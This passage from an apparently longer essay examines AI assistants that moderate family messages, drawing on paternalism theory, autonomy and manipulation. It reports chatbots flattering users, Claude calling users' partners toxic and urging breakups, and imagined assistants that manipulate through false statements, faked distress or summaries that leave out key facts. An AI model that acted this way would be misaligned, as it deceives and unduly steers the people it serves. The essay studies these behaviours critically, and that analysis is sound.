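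These results are a good argument for less flattery, but they don't show that an assistant should actively correct people. There was no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Participants were also either talking to the chatbot about a conflict or reading a reply to someone who had asked for advice. They might have reacted differently to an assistant that interrupted them.

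Being more willing to apologise isn't always an improvement. In the imagined conflicts, other people had already judged the participant to be in the wrong. For the live chat, Cheng and colleagues write in their October 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. Some of these participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and the critical chatbot still disapproved of what they had done. If Ana's brother did leave her to do all the work, an assistant that talks her into apologising has made things worse.

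### Handing over moral judgement

An assistant that neither flatters Ana nor blames her unfairly could still harm her if she stops making up her own mind. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. To avoid having researchers read private chats, they used language models to classify the conversations by their potential for three kinds of harm: users coming to believe false things, handing over their moral judgements, or acting against their own values.

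For moral judgements, a conversation counted as mild if the user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion on values. It was moderate if the user regularly treated the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person", and severe if the user handed over moral judgement systematically. The main frequencies were:

- Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe levels of the other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.
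- Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.
- Signs that harm had actually occurred were rarer still. They appeared in 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The researchers detected no cases for moral judgements.

The absence of cases in the last category is only weakly reassuring. The method could detect harm only if users revealed it in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret, and someone who has fully adopted an AI's moral views has no reason to regret doing so.

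In some conversations, Claude judged a user's relationship over dozens or even hundreds of exchanges. Users asked "am I wrong" or "did I handle it correctly". Claude called their partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave, and some ended relationships based on its verdicts. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This is a more serious version of the worry that couples in the SpeakSoftly study had about losing their own words.

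This evidence counts more clearly against an AI that takes its user's side than against one that corrects the user. Flattery was the most common way that conversations risked distorting beliefs, and in the examples of moral judgement, the AI mostly condemned someone other than the user. But Sharma and colleagues think an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's risks disempowering the user, even if the substitution is well-intentioned. They would prefer an AI that helps people clarify their own values.

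That advice protects Ana better than it protects her brother. A person who sees the facts clearly and acts on cruel values isn't disempowered in this sense. The researchers excluded users with obviously malicious aims, but most people who hurt their relatives do so out of anger or thoughtlessness, not malice. Clarifying their values will help only if those values include kindness.

Experiments show that a chatbot can shift people's moral views for at least two weeks. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that morality consists in following rules, such as a rule against killing, even when breaking them would do more good. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. The first experiment had three stages:

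1. 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone.
2. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again.
3. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

People moved towards the view of the chatbot they had talked to. After the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their deontological leanings and 0.98 in their utilitarian ones, both large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

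In a second experiment, 274 Americans also rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, on subjects from abortion to compulsory vaccination. Talking to the deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological leanings, and people with stronger deontological leanings tended to be less supportive of nearly all the policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalised the chatbots' arguments, but some participants may have just remembered their answers, because the last stage reused dilemmas they had already talked through. The chatbots also argued for a single theory through 20 discussions in a row, which is far more concentrated than an occasional remark about an insult.

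People can change their views without losing judgement. Ana might hear a good argument for keeping promises and be right to accept it. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether participants became worse at thinking through dilemmas by themselves, which is what the objection about eroded judgement predicts. The greater worry from their results is that one company's choice of moral theory could shift many users' views in the same direction.

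### What happens when the help stops

Some lost skills don't matter much. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which few people need now that they have satellite navigation. They think losing a skill disempowers people only if they need that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. Ana probably loses little by forgetting a few polite phrases. But if she can no longer tell that the word "parasite" will hurt, she has lost a skill she needs at the dinner table, where there is no assistant.

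A study of driving shows how help with avoiding conflict can stop people from learning to accommodate each other. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had pairs of strangers drive small robot cars over the internet. The cars approached each other on a single-lane road, and players earned more the faster they got to the other end. In the researchers' notation, a clear run earns b and swerving off the road costs c:

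- if one player swerves, that player earns b − c and the other earns b;
- if both swerve, each earns b − c;
- if neither swerves, they crash and earn nothing.

Players who take turns giving way each earn 2b − c over two rounds, more than the 2b − 2c they would each earn if both swerved every time.

Some cars braked automatically before a collision and left the next move to the driver. Others swerved automatically at the last moment. With automatic steering, two players who both go straight earn b − c*, where c* is the cost of the automatic swerve. If c* is no greater than c, a player never does better by giving way. The table shows how often players took turns over the ten rounds, depending on whether they could send each other the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

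| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking also made it more common for one player to give way. When players could not send messages, this rose from 34.6% of rounds to 48.6%. With automatic steering, players drove faster and rarely sent messages. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers switched automatic steering off after five rounds, and players did not start giving way more often. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) later compared real robot cars with virtual ones. Real cars made people more willing to reciprocate, but automatic steering outweighed this effect.

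A prompt to reconsider resembles automatic braking, because it stops Ana and then leaves the decision to her. Software that quietly softens whatever she writes is more like automatic steering. If she knows her brother will never see an insult, she has less reason to hold it back, and if he knows about the software, he has less reason to thank her for a kind message.

The comparison is limited because the players who lost automatic steering had never learned to take turns with each other. The system prevented a norm from forming, but the experiment doesn't show that it destroyed one. Only 15 pairs took part in that condition, and they had just five rounds to adjust, whereas Ana and her brother have decades of practice. Automatic steering also reduced crashes and raised earnings, from about 56 to 65 cents a round among players who could send messages. Those benefits could be worth some loss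 of courtesy on a road, but a large part of what people value in a family is their willingness to make allowances for each other.

It is also uncertain how far habits learned with a machine carry over to people. *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied children who had learned to say "bungo" to make a talking agent speed up. A parent and a researcher then also spoke slowly to them. According to Loh Down on Science, only 18% of the children said "bungo" to the researcher, who was a stranger. They used it with their parents, but as a game. Hiniker told GeekWire that the children took the "socially safe route" with the stranger and followed the norm of not interrupting.

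This should reassure parents who worry that bossing a voice assistant about will make their children rude. It is less encouraging for moral improvement, because children who keep rudeness to machines separate from their dealings with people might do the same with politeness. But a made-up word is a poor test of the effects of years of habit, and in the University of Washington's account of the study (2021), Hiniker allows that talking to such agents could still subtly affect a child's tone or choice of words.

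### Could an assistant train people to need it less?

An assistant designed only to help Ana improve would, like a driving instructor, step in less and less until she no longer needed it. It could start by asking her to guess how her brother will take a message before it offers its own view. As her guesses improve, it could comment less often, and later only ask her to look back over the week. This combines the pause of automatic braking with Klincewicz's evening review, and leaves most of the judging to her.

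Researchers would have to take the assistant away to find out whether people have improved. While it is running, people may send fewer insults only because it catches them. Users in Twitter's experiment wrote somewhat fewer offensive replies over time, but they could receive prompts throughout, so nobody knows whether the change would have lasted if the prompts had stopped.

A better trial would randomly assign some families to have no assistant and others to have one for six months, then switch it off and keep counting. Suppose that families without an assistant send N insults a month, families with the assistant running send A, and the same families send O after losing it. The share of the improvement that lasts is

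(N − O) / (N − A).

With invented figures of N = 20 and A = 10, the possible results mean quite different things:

| Insults a month after the assistant is gone (O) | Share that lasts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 60% | people learned something |
| 20 | 0% | the assistant helped only while it was running |
| 25 | −50% | people became worse at restraining themselves than if they had never had it |

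The researchers shouldn't let the assistant count the insults, because Ana may have learned which ones it misses. They would also need to ask her brother how she treats him on the phone and in person, where the assistant had no influence. Even an accurate count would miss some failures, since it would fall to zero if Ana stopped talking to him.

Some people might find lasting dependence acceptable. Nobody expects glasses to train their wearer to see without them, and a person who has struggled with a bad temper for 40 years may be glad of prompts for the rest of their life. But prompts, unlike glasses, involve a judgment about how the person ought to behave, so the person would still need to be able to tell when a prompt is wrong.

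Companies have little commercial reason to make their assistants unnecessary. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies as better and were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. If a company judges its assistant by ratings and regular use, it will see a family that has learned to manage without the assistant as a lost customer.

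## Paternalism and autonomy

An assistant that made Ana permanently kinder to her brother might still wrong her, because how she treats him may be her own business. Critics often call such systems paternalistic, but the word may not fit a prompt to reconsider an insult. Ana can dismiss the prompt with a tap, so it may hardly interfere with her, and it may be there for her brother's good rather than hers.

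### Autonomy, and what it requires of a machine

Autonomy is both the capacity to govern one's life by one's own judgement and the exercise of that capacity. Ana has the capacity if she can work out what she wants from her family and act on it, and she exercises it when she does so. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, add that full autonomy includes self-respect and respect from other people. They count money and information as preconditions of autonomy, not as parts of it.

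Following Kant, Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that people who have the capacity for autonomy aren't using it when they act on an urge without asking whether there is any reason to, even if nobody interferes. If Ana types "parasite" in anger, a prompt that makes her stop and think could therefore increase her autonomy, but it could also reduce it if she gets used to obeying the assistant without forming her own view.

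Can a machine respect anyone's autonomy? Laitinen and Sahlgren think that only moral agents can literally do so, because only they have duties. But a clock, which has no duty to tell the time, still ought to be such that people can read the time from it. In the same way, an AI system ought to be such that it doesn't obstruct human autonomy, and the duty to make it so belongs to its designers, sellers and users. Several of their requirements apply to Ana's assistant:

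- it should not interfere with her decisions about what is best for her;
- any nudge it uses should be one that its makers could openly declare and users could accept;
- it should discourage her from deferring to it instead of judging for herself;
- it should not imply that she is incapable of running her own life.

More important considerations can override these requirements, and small restrictions barely count. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's contrast between a law that hinders someone's religion, which is a serious matter, and a red light, which hardly violates anyone's autonomy. A pause before one insult is like the red light, whereas an assistant that tried to decide whether Ana should break off contact with her brother would be much closer to the law on religion.

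### Two definitions of paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when three conditions hold:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does Z without Y's consent.
3. X does Z only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

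Acting without someone's consent is different from acting against their will. If the assistant secretly delayed Ana's messages for her own good, it would be acting without her consent even though she had never objected.

In 2000, Seana Shiffrin proposed a rival account, which defines paternalism as substituting one's own judgement for another person's, on a matter that is legitimately theirs to control, because one thinks one's own is better. On this account, paternalism is wrong because it disrespects a competent adult. Suppose Ana's mother secretly rewrites a letter from Ana to a friend because she thinks Ana handles her friendships badly. If she does it for the friend's sake, Dworkin's third condition is not met, but on Shiffrin's account it can still be paternalism because the friendship is Ana's to manage.

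Philosophers also distinguish several kinds of paternalism. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the examples are invented.

| Kind | What it permits | Example in the family chat |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | interfering to check that a choice is informed and voluntary | asking whether Ana knows the whole family will see her message |
| Hard | sometimes interfering even with an informed, voluntary choice | blocking a message that she has calmly decided to send |
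| Weak | correcting the means people use to reach their own ends | stopping an insult because she wants her brother's help and it would put him off |
| Strong | also overriding ends that seem mistaken | pushing her to make up when she wants to end contact |
| Welfare | protecting health, happiness and the like | sparing her a sleepless night |
| Moral | protecting or improving someone's character | stopping her because cruelty would make her a worse person |

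These labels can overlap. An assistant that tries to make Ana less cruel when she sees nothing wrong with cruelty practises both moral and strong paternalism. Borenstein and Arkin imagine robots that nudge their owners towards justice. This nudging would be moral paternalism if its aim were the owner's own good and the owner had not agreed to it.

### Three reasons for the same prompt

Suppose Ana is about to send her brother an insult and sees the prompt "This might hurt him. Send anyway?" The company that runs the chat could have added this prompt to spare her regret, to protect her brother or to keep the family civil.

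Only the wish to spare Ana regret is plainly a paternalist reason on Dworkin's account, because it concerns her own good. If she never agreed to the prompt, it also meets his condition that the person has not consented. The prompt is then paternalistic if it interferes with her liberty or autonomy, which is doubtful when she can send the message with one more tap.

Protecting her brother is harm prevention. Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that the only good reason to interfere with a person's liberty is to protect others. An insult is a small harm compared with those that justify laws, but a one-tap prompt also interferes much less than a law does.

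The exception is when Ana's brother enjoys trading insults with her, because an assistant that protects him from them is overriding his judgement about his own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism gives the similar example of a ban on making cigarettes. The ban restricts manufacturers, but its basic justification is paternalist, because the smokers it protects have consented to the risk. This is known as impure paternalism. Similarly, the assistant would be restricting Ana to protect her brother from insults he has consented to.

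A company that wants its assistant "to keep the family civil" could have several reasons. If it wants to protect relatives who dislike reading insults, this is another case of harm prevention. If it thinks insults are wrong even when nobody minds them, its reason is moralism, which means interfering with conduct because it is wrong, whether or not it harms anyone. If it thinks wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer's own character and wants to prevent that harm, its reason is moral paternalism. If the company would still want the assistant to object when Ana and her brother happily call each other parasites in a private chat, and not for the good of either of them, its reason is moralism.

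Companies will usually have more than one reason for a prompt, and Dworkin wonders whether "only" in the third condition is too strict. One useful test is whether the company would keep the prompt if one of the reasons disappeared. If the assistant also stops Ana before she sends a grovelling apology, which would hurt nobody but her, it is probably meant partly for her own good. If it reacts only to messages that could hurt someone else, the benefit to her is presumably incidental.

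Shiffrin's account may cover all three reasons, because it doesn't require the aim to be Ana's own good. A company could act for her brother's sake and still assume that it knows better than she does how siblings should talk. That would be paternalism if her tone with him is hers to control. But her control is limited, because he also has a say in the relationship and she has no right to threaten him. Much of the disagreement about the assistant is about where Ana's own affairs end, and one has to decide that before applying the account.

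In another way, Shiffrin's account may be narrower. The prompt doesn't seem to replace Ana's judgement, since it leaves the final decision to her, whereas software that silently rewrites her message clearly does, whoever is meant to benefit.

### Can software be paternalist?

Both definitions refer to what someone believes, and it isn't obvious that an assistant believes anything. Kühler (2021) argues in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps* that goal-directed behaviour is enough. An app that analyses users' data and steers them towards health behaves as if it had an idea of what is good for them. The app can be the paternalist even if a company or an insurer is behind it, just as an older child can be paternalistic when parents tell them to look after a younger one.

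Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, accepts most of this but thinks Kühler underestimates what AI can do. Their main disagreements concern the kinds of paternalism:

- Kühler thinks a health app can be neither weak nor strong, because it can't tell whether its user values health as a means or as an end. Hofmann replies that AI systems can infer people's preferences, and so can either serve their ends or override them.
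- Kühler thinks an app can be a hard paternalist only if it controls something in the user's surroundings, such as a car that won't start for a drunk driver. Hofmann points out that software can simply block options.
- Kühler doubts that an app could check whether a choice is autonomous. Hofmann answers that a system can test whether people have understood the key facts before they decide.

Hofmann seems right about current systems. An assistant based on a language model can ask Ana what she wants from her brother, which the health apps of 2021 could not do. But a quarrel usually raises doubts about whether she is acting freely, and finding that out is harder than asking whether she has understood the facts.

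Hofmann also discusses many ways in which AI can weaken autonomy, such as invented facts, lost skills and adverts aimed at insecure people. These are not paternalism, because none of them is for the user's own good. Hofmann asks how users can then know that a system restricts them in their own interest and not in its developer's. If the company prompts Ana because pleasant chats keep families subscribed, it can't defend the prompt by appealing to her welfare. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, would see this as closer to exploitation, in which one party steers another for someone else's material gain.

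### The objection from autonomy

People who find the assistant objectionable could put their case like this:

1. People may conduct their relationships by their own lights.
2. The assistant's intervention interferes with this.
3. They did not consent to it.
4. Its benefit does not outweigh the interference.
5. Therefore the intervention is wrong.

The objection's first premise holds in many cases. Ana may be blunt with her brother, stop speaking to him or keep trading insults that they both enjoy. But the premise doesn't entitle her to harm him, so it supports the objection better when the assistant polices her tone than when it responds to a threat.

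Families complicate the premise, because many people think relatives may interfere in ways that strangers may not. The philosopher David Enoch suggests it would be much worse for a distant colleague to hide sweets from him for his own good than for his wife to. If so, Ana's parents might have more right than the company to switch on the prompt for her.

Bengtson and Midtgaard disagree in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that relatives have stronger reasons to promote each other's welfare, but argue that relatives may also have a stronger duty to respect each other's autonomy, and the two could cancel out. They think people may be more annoyed if their partner signs them up for a gym than if their doctor does. They also think paternalism seems more acceptable in families partly because relatives have often consented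 to it or are working on something together. Ana and her brother do share the care of their mother, but that doesn't show that either has agreed to let the other's parents, or a piece of software, supervise their messages, so it would be better to ask them.

### One tap, or one tap every day

The claim that the assistant interferes is weakest when it shows Ana a single prompt that she can dismiss. The 2014 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) raises the question of why nudges should count as paternalism at all. People ordinarily contrast paternalism with giving someone information or good arguments, and "This might hurt him" is information. But Sunstein's *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026) lists warnings and reminders among paternalistic interventions that preserve freedom. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "paternalism", since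 both sides accept that Ana remains free to send the message.

London and Heidari offer a more precise way to ask what an intervention takes away. Let Q be the set of options a person has before the intervention and Q′ the set afterwards. The function v scores each option on every dimension that matters to the person on reflection. M is the set of options in Q that no other option beats, where beating means scoring at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. An intervention is permissible only if

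for every b in M, there is some b′ in Q′ that scores at least as well as b on every dimension.

London and Heidari are thinking of whole ways of living, but the test also works for a single message. Suppose Ana cares about being honest with her brother and about peace in the family, and would score her options like this:

| Option | Honesty | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| The insult | 6 | 1 |
| A blunt message without insults | 9 | 3 |
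| A gentle message | 7 | 7 |
| Saying nothing | 2 | 8 |

The blunt message is better than the insult on both counts, so M contains the other three options. A prompt passes the test because it removes no options. Blocking the insult would also pass, because Ana could still be blunt. But softening every harsh message would fail, because it would leave her no option that scores 9 for honesty. This is true even if she didn't want to be that honest on this occasion, because the choice among the options in M is hers.

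London and Heidari intend the test as a minimum, so an intervention can pass it and still be unacceptable. The test also depends on scores that the assistant can only guess. For example, if Ana and her brother show affection by insulting each other, the first row of the table is wrong.

The test also doesn't distinguish a prompt that appears once from one that returns every day. Ana could lose no options and still have good reason to complain about a year of daily prompts. With the invented detector from earlier, more than 260 of the 365 prompts would flag messages that broke no norm. Even the justified prompts would repeatedly imply that somebody doubts her ability to talk to her own family, and Laitinen and Sahlgren think AI systems shouldn't send that kind of message. A daily limit would help a little, but an off switch would help much more.

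### Consent, and asking in advance to be stopped

Ana may have agreed to the prompts when she accepted the terms of the chat. Kühler argues that consenting to an app doesn't mean consenting to every influence it has, particularly the ones users don't know about. If a health app leaves certain foods out of its suggestions without telling users, they haven't agreed to those omissions just by installing it. Kühler compares this to letting a friend influence your everyday decisions. The friend may offer advice unasked, but you could still complain if the friend hid good options from you.

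A visible prompt works better here than a silent filter, because Ana learns what she agreed to the first time the prompt appears. Her consent still covers only her own side of the conversation, and whether her brother and the others also need to agree is a question of legitimacy.

A user's consent is clearest when she asks in advance to be stopped. London and Heidari describe people who know they send messages they regret when drunk and who, before going out, install software to block those messages. Some programs use simple maths problems to test whether users are drunk. London and Heidari call this justified paternalism because users choose it themselves to prevent behaviour they can foresee, and it restricts them only briefly and in one respect. It may not be paternalism under Dworkin's definition, because the user consented.

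Advance requests for restraint become difficult to handle when the person later objects. Suppose Ana tells the assistant to hold any rude message to her brother until morning. At 11 one night she writes one, the assistant holds it, and she demands that it be sent at once. If she is in the mood she had foreseen, her earlier request should count for more than her present one. But she may have just learned that her brother plans to borrow more money from their mother at breakfast, and decided for good reasons to confront him that night. In that case she has changed her mind, and holding the message would defeat her purpose.

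The assistant can't easily tell which has happened, so Ana should be able to override the lock, but not with a single tap. An angry person can still solve a maths problem, so a ten-minute wait would be a better test, since anger often fades sooner than reasons do. Ana should also be able to cancel the whole arrangement when she is calm. Mill opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery because they would be using their freedom to give it up permanently, and a lock that Ana could never remove would have the same flaw on a very small scale.

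### Anger, and when paternalism is justified

Without such a request, a defender of the assistant might argue that Ana's anger temporarily impairs her judgement. This argument appeals to soft paternalism, which *Paternalism* (Arneson 1998) describes as the view that paternalism is justifiable only if the person did not choose the act in a substantially voluntary way. In Mill's example, a traveller is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody shares a language in which to warn them. A bystander may forcibly stop the traveller to find out whether they know about the damage. Soft paternalists hold that a traveller who knows and still wants to cross must be free to do so.

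A prompt to reconsider fits this model well. It stops Ana just long enough to ask whether she means her message, and if she does, the message is sent. Her answer may be unreliable, because an angry person can press "send" a second time without thinking. If she still wanted to send the message after a ten-minute delay, that would be better evidence that she means it, but the delay would also interfere with her more.

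Anger is also a much less reliable sign of impaired judgement than drunkenness. If Ana is furious because her brother lied to their mother, her anger may come from a correct view of what he did. If anger alone made a choice involuntary, the assistant could intervene in every serious quarrel, even when someone is rightly standing up for themselves. The important question is whether Ana would stand by the message later, and she knows more about that than the assistant does.

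London and Heidari set out four conditions for justified paternalism, drawing the first three from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Their example is someone so absorbed in conversation that they step onto a downtown train when they want to go uptown. A friend may pull them off if:

1. the friend knows what they would choose if they were well informed and had thought about it;
2. they are unaware of some fact that would lead them to choose differently;
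3. there is no way to tell them in time;
4. the means are proportionate, so the friend may grab their hand but not stop the whole train.

Blocking Ana's insult for her own good would be justified only if the assistant could tell what she would want on reflection, which is hard without information about the family. It would also need relevant information that she lacks, such as that her brother missed her calls because he was at the hospital. Even then, blocking would usually fail the third condition, because the message, unlike a train leaving in seconds, can wait while the assistant tells her about the hospital. Once she knows, there is no further case for blocking it. These conditions will therefore rarely justify more than a prompt, which agrees with London and Heidari's view that justified paternalism is rare and that AI systems should avoid paternalism where possible.

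The conditions require ignorance of a fact, which fits anger badly. Angry people often know all the facts but weigh them differently than they will tomorrow. The same is often true of drunk people, so software that blocks drunken messages is hard to justify by these conditions alone. It is justified mainly by the user's earlier request for it.

### Whose benefit counts

The remaining premise, that the benefit doesn't outweigh the interference, depends on the reason for the prompt. There is better evidence that prompts and suggested wording help other people than that they help the sender. There was little sign that Twitter's prompts spared users regret, and the suggestions in the gun-law experiment mainly benefited the other person. The main exception is SpeakSoftly, whose users reported benefits to themselves. A company that defends its prompt as good for the sender therefore relies on the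 weaker evidence and invites the charge of paternalism.

Some philosophers think the benefit to the sender shouldn't count at all without the sender's permission. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) presents Jonathan Parry's argument that competent people have a right to control how others use their good as a justification, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. A neighbour can't repaint Ana's house just because it would look better. On this view, the company also can't justify interfering with her by pointing to the regret she would avoid, unless she has agreed. Ana's permission isn't needed to count her brother's hurt feelings, because they concern his good, but he has the same right over it and may not want the company's protection.

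Even people willing to weigh harms against benefits have to decide what counts as a benefit. If a good life includes making one's own decisions, then Ana loses something whenever the assistant makes one for her, even a good one. She loses almost nothing when she reads a prompt and ignores it, but more when the company has decided in advance what a good relationship looks like. Kühler thinks health apps need a public debate about what health is and how much it matters relative to other things, because outsiders define the app's goal. Such a debate is needed even more for civility, because families disagree widely about how politely siblings should talk, whereas nearly everyone wants to be healthy.

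Kühler also wants apps to translate their results into reasons that users can understand, because trusting an app blindly could infantilise them. If an app tells Ana, "He told you last week that this word hurts him", she can think about that reason and possibly reject it, whereas if it shows her only "Low civility score", she has no reason to consider and can only decide whether to obey.

### Children and older people

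Each premise applies differently if the sender is a child. Mill thought that anyone who interferes with a competent adult must justify it, but that with a child the burden falls on those who object. On Shiffrin's account, guiding a child isn't paternalism, because it doesn't treat a competent adult as less than one. A parent can therefore turn on a prompt for a nine-year-old without the child's consent. But this authority belongs to the parents, and a company doesn't acquire it just because a child uses its app.

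Children still have some claim to run their own lives. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that people whose capacity for autonomy isn't yet fully developed have a right to take part in decisions about themselves, and that it is wrong to stop them from developing that capacity. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, observes that being treated like a child often offends even a child's dignity. An assistant for a nine-year-old could ask how a cousin might feel on reading a message, and leave the child to answer. By 16, the child should have a say in whether the assistant reads the messages, because learning to handle quarrels involves handling some badly.

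Old age alone doesn't change any of the premises, since a competent 80-year-old has the same claim as Ana to conduct her relationships in her own way. Reliance on an assistant can make a difference, especially when memory declines. In *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, London, Razin and colleagues discuss systems that would act without being asked, for example by summarising conversations or dealing with the user's family and carers. They focus on people with mild cognitive impairment who buy and operate the assistant themselves.

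Suppose Ana's mother uses such an assistant to keep track of her phone calls. Its summary of a tense call with her son mentions his visit on Sunday but leaves out that he asked for another loan and became angry when she hesitated. The omission avoids conflict, but it also deprives her of information she needs to decide how to treat him. Ana would notice the omission, but her mother may not, because she relies on the summary instead of her memory.

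Her original consent protects her less than Ana's protects Ana. London and colleagues point out that people have to plan and anticipate their needs to set up today's assistants, and these are among the abilities that may be declining. Asking her to check everything the assistant does would make it nearly useless to her. Even a prompt interferes more in her case, because someone who depends on an assistant to get through the day may take "Send anyway?" as a warning not to send the message.

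An assistant that never steps in unasked also poses a risk, because it can't help people who forget to ask. London and colleagues suggest that a system with this much access to someone's life should act as a fiduciary, like a trustee who has to put the client's interests first. For people who can no longer make a particular decision, London and Heidari point to the standard courts use when they require someone deciding for a patient to choose what the patient would have chosen by their own values. By that standard, if Ana's mother always preferred a frank row to a polite silence, her assistant should tell her about the loan.

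## Manipulation and hidden influence

If an assistant leaves the loan out of its summary, every sentence in the summary could be true, and Ana's mother would still treat her son differently than if she knew about it. Many people would call this manipulation, which is influence through trickery, concealment or pressure instead of reasons. Manipulation isn't always paternalistic, since an assistant could trick Ana into being civil purely for her brother's sake.

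### Three accounts and four cases

Suppose a designer is considering four ways to stop Ana from insulting her brother:

- a plain reminder of the rule, "We agreed not to post insults here";
- the true statement "Most people in this chat have never posted an insult";
- the same statement when it is false;
- a household robot that hangs its head and whimpers when she shouts at him, although it feels nothing.

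Nearly everyone would accept the reminder and object to the false statement. The other two are harder, and accounts of manipulation disagree about them.

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The usual example is subliminal advertising, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that such advertising probably works much less well than people imagine. Taken literally, this account covers very little. It excludes even the false statement, which works because Ana reasons from it and concludes that an insult would make her stand out. If we broaden the account to include every non-rational influence, it covers too much, such as asking Ana to imagine how she would feel if she received the message.

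Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in ways they aren't, and couldn't easily become, aware of. It often exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The false statement is manipulative on this account because Ana can't see that it is false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people usually notice when someone is nagging them or trying to make them feel guilty, and most of us call that manipulation too. For example, an assistant that wrote "Your mother would be so disappointed" twenty times a day would be pressuring the user openly.

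A third account treats manipulation as trickery. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes a manipulator as someone who tries to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Leaving out relevant facts also counts as manipulation, so this account explains what is wrong with the summary that omits the loan.

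It also explains how a true statement can be manipulative. Suppose an AI tells Ana that most people in the chat never post insults. This is relevant if she is about to call her brother a parasite. But if she wants to confront him about lying to their mother, and the statement makes her drop the subject, it has distracted her from what matters.

In an example from Noggle, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and when it is Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that his wishes will count for more than they should. The robot's whimpering similarly gives its apparent feelings weight in a quarrel where they should have none. The robot could draw attention to the brother's feelings, which do matter, by saying "He looks upset", so a designer who wants only that does not need the whimpering.

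| | Bypasses reasoning? | Hidden influence? | Trickery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | no | no | no |
| True statement | only if Ana conforms without thinking | only if she can't tell why she is seeing it | only if it distracts her from something more relevant |
| False statement | no | yes | yes |
| Robot that acts hurt | partly, because sympathy can come before thought | only if she doesn't know it is an act | yes, if she gives its "feelings" weight |

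Even if Ana knows the whimpering is an act, she may give in because she can't stand the noise. That is pressure, which the 1996 account handles less well. In a 2025 theory, Noggle says such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, so both trickery and pressure induce mistakes. Ana would make such a mistake if she thought her complaint was justified but dropped it only to quiet the robot.

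Noggle's account seems the most useful for judging an assistant, because it is about what an influence does to Ana's thinking. On this account, some appeals to emotion are acceptable, since guilt may be what the situation calls for. Some rewards are acceptable too, such as the thumbs-up signs in SpeakSoftly for couples who already wanted to argue more kindly. The drawback is that someone has to decide which facts are relevant and which emotions fit, which is harder than checking whether an influence was hidden. Noggle concedes that reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance.

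### What AI adds to nudging

A poster about civility shows everyone the same words. Calboli observes in *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?* that people who design nudges usually tailor them to groups at most, for instance by sending different reminders to students at different stages of an application. A robot that recognises faces can tailor its nudges to one person. An assistant in the family chat could learn that Ana responds to any mention of her mother and that her brother responds to comparisons with his friends.

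An AI system could keep adjusting how it influences a person after every message. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this a "hypernudge", meaning a nudge that uses large amounts of data to adapt continuously to the person it is steering.

Personalisation makes nudges harder to challenge. If everyone sees the same warning label on sugary drinks, people can discuss it and campaign against it. Koralus argues that if each person gets a different nudge, people lose the shared experience they need to hold anyone to account. Ana and her brother, for example, might never find out that the assistant treats them differently.

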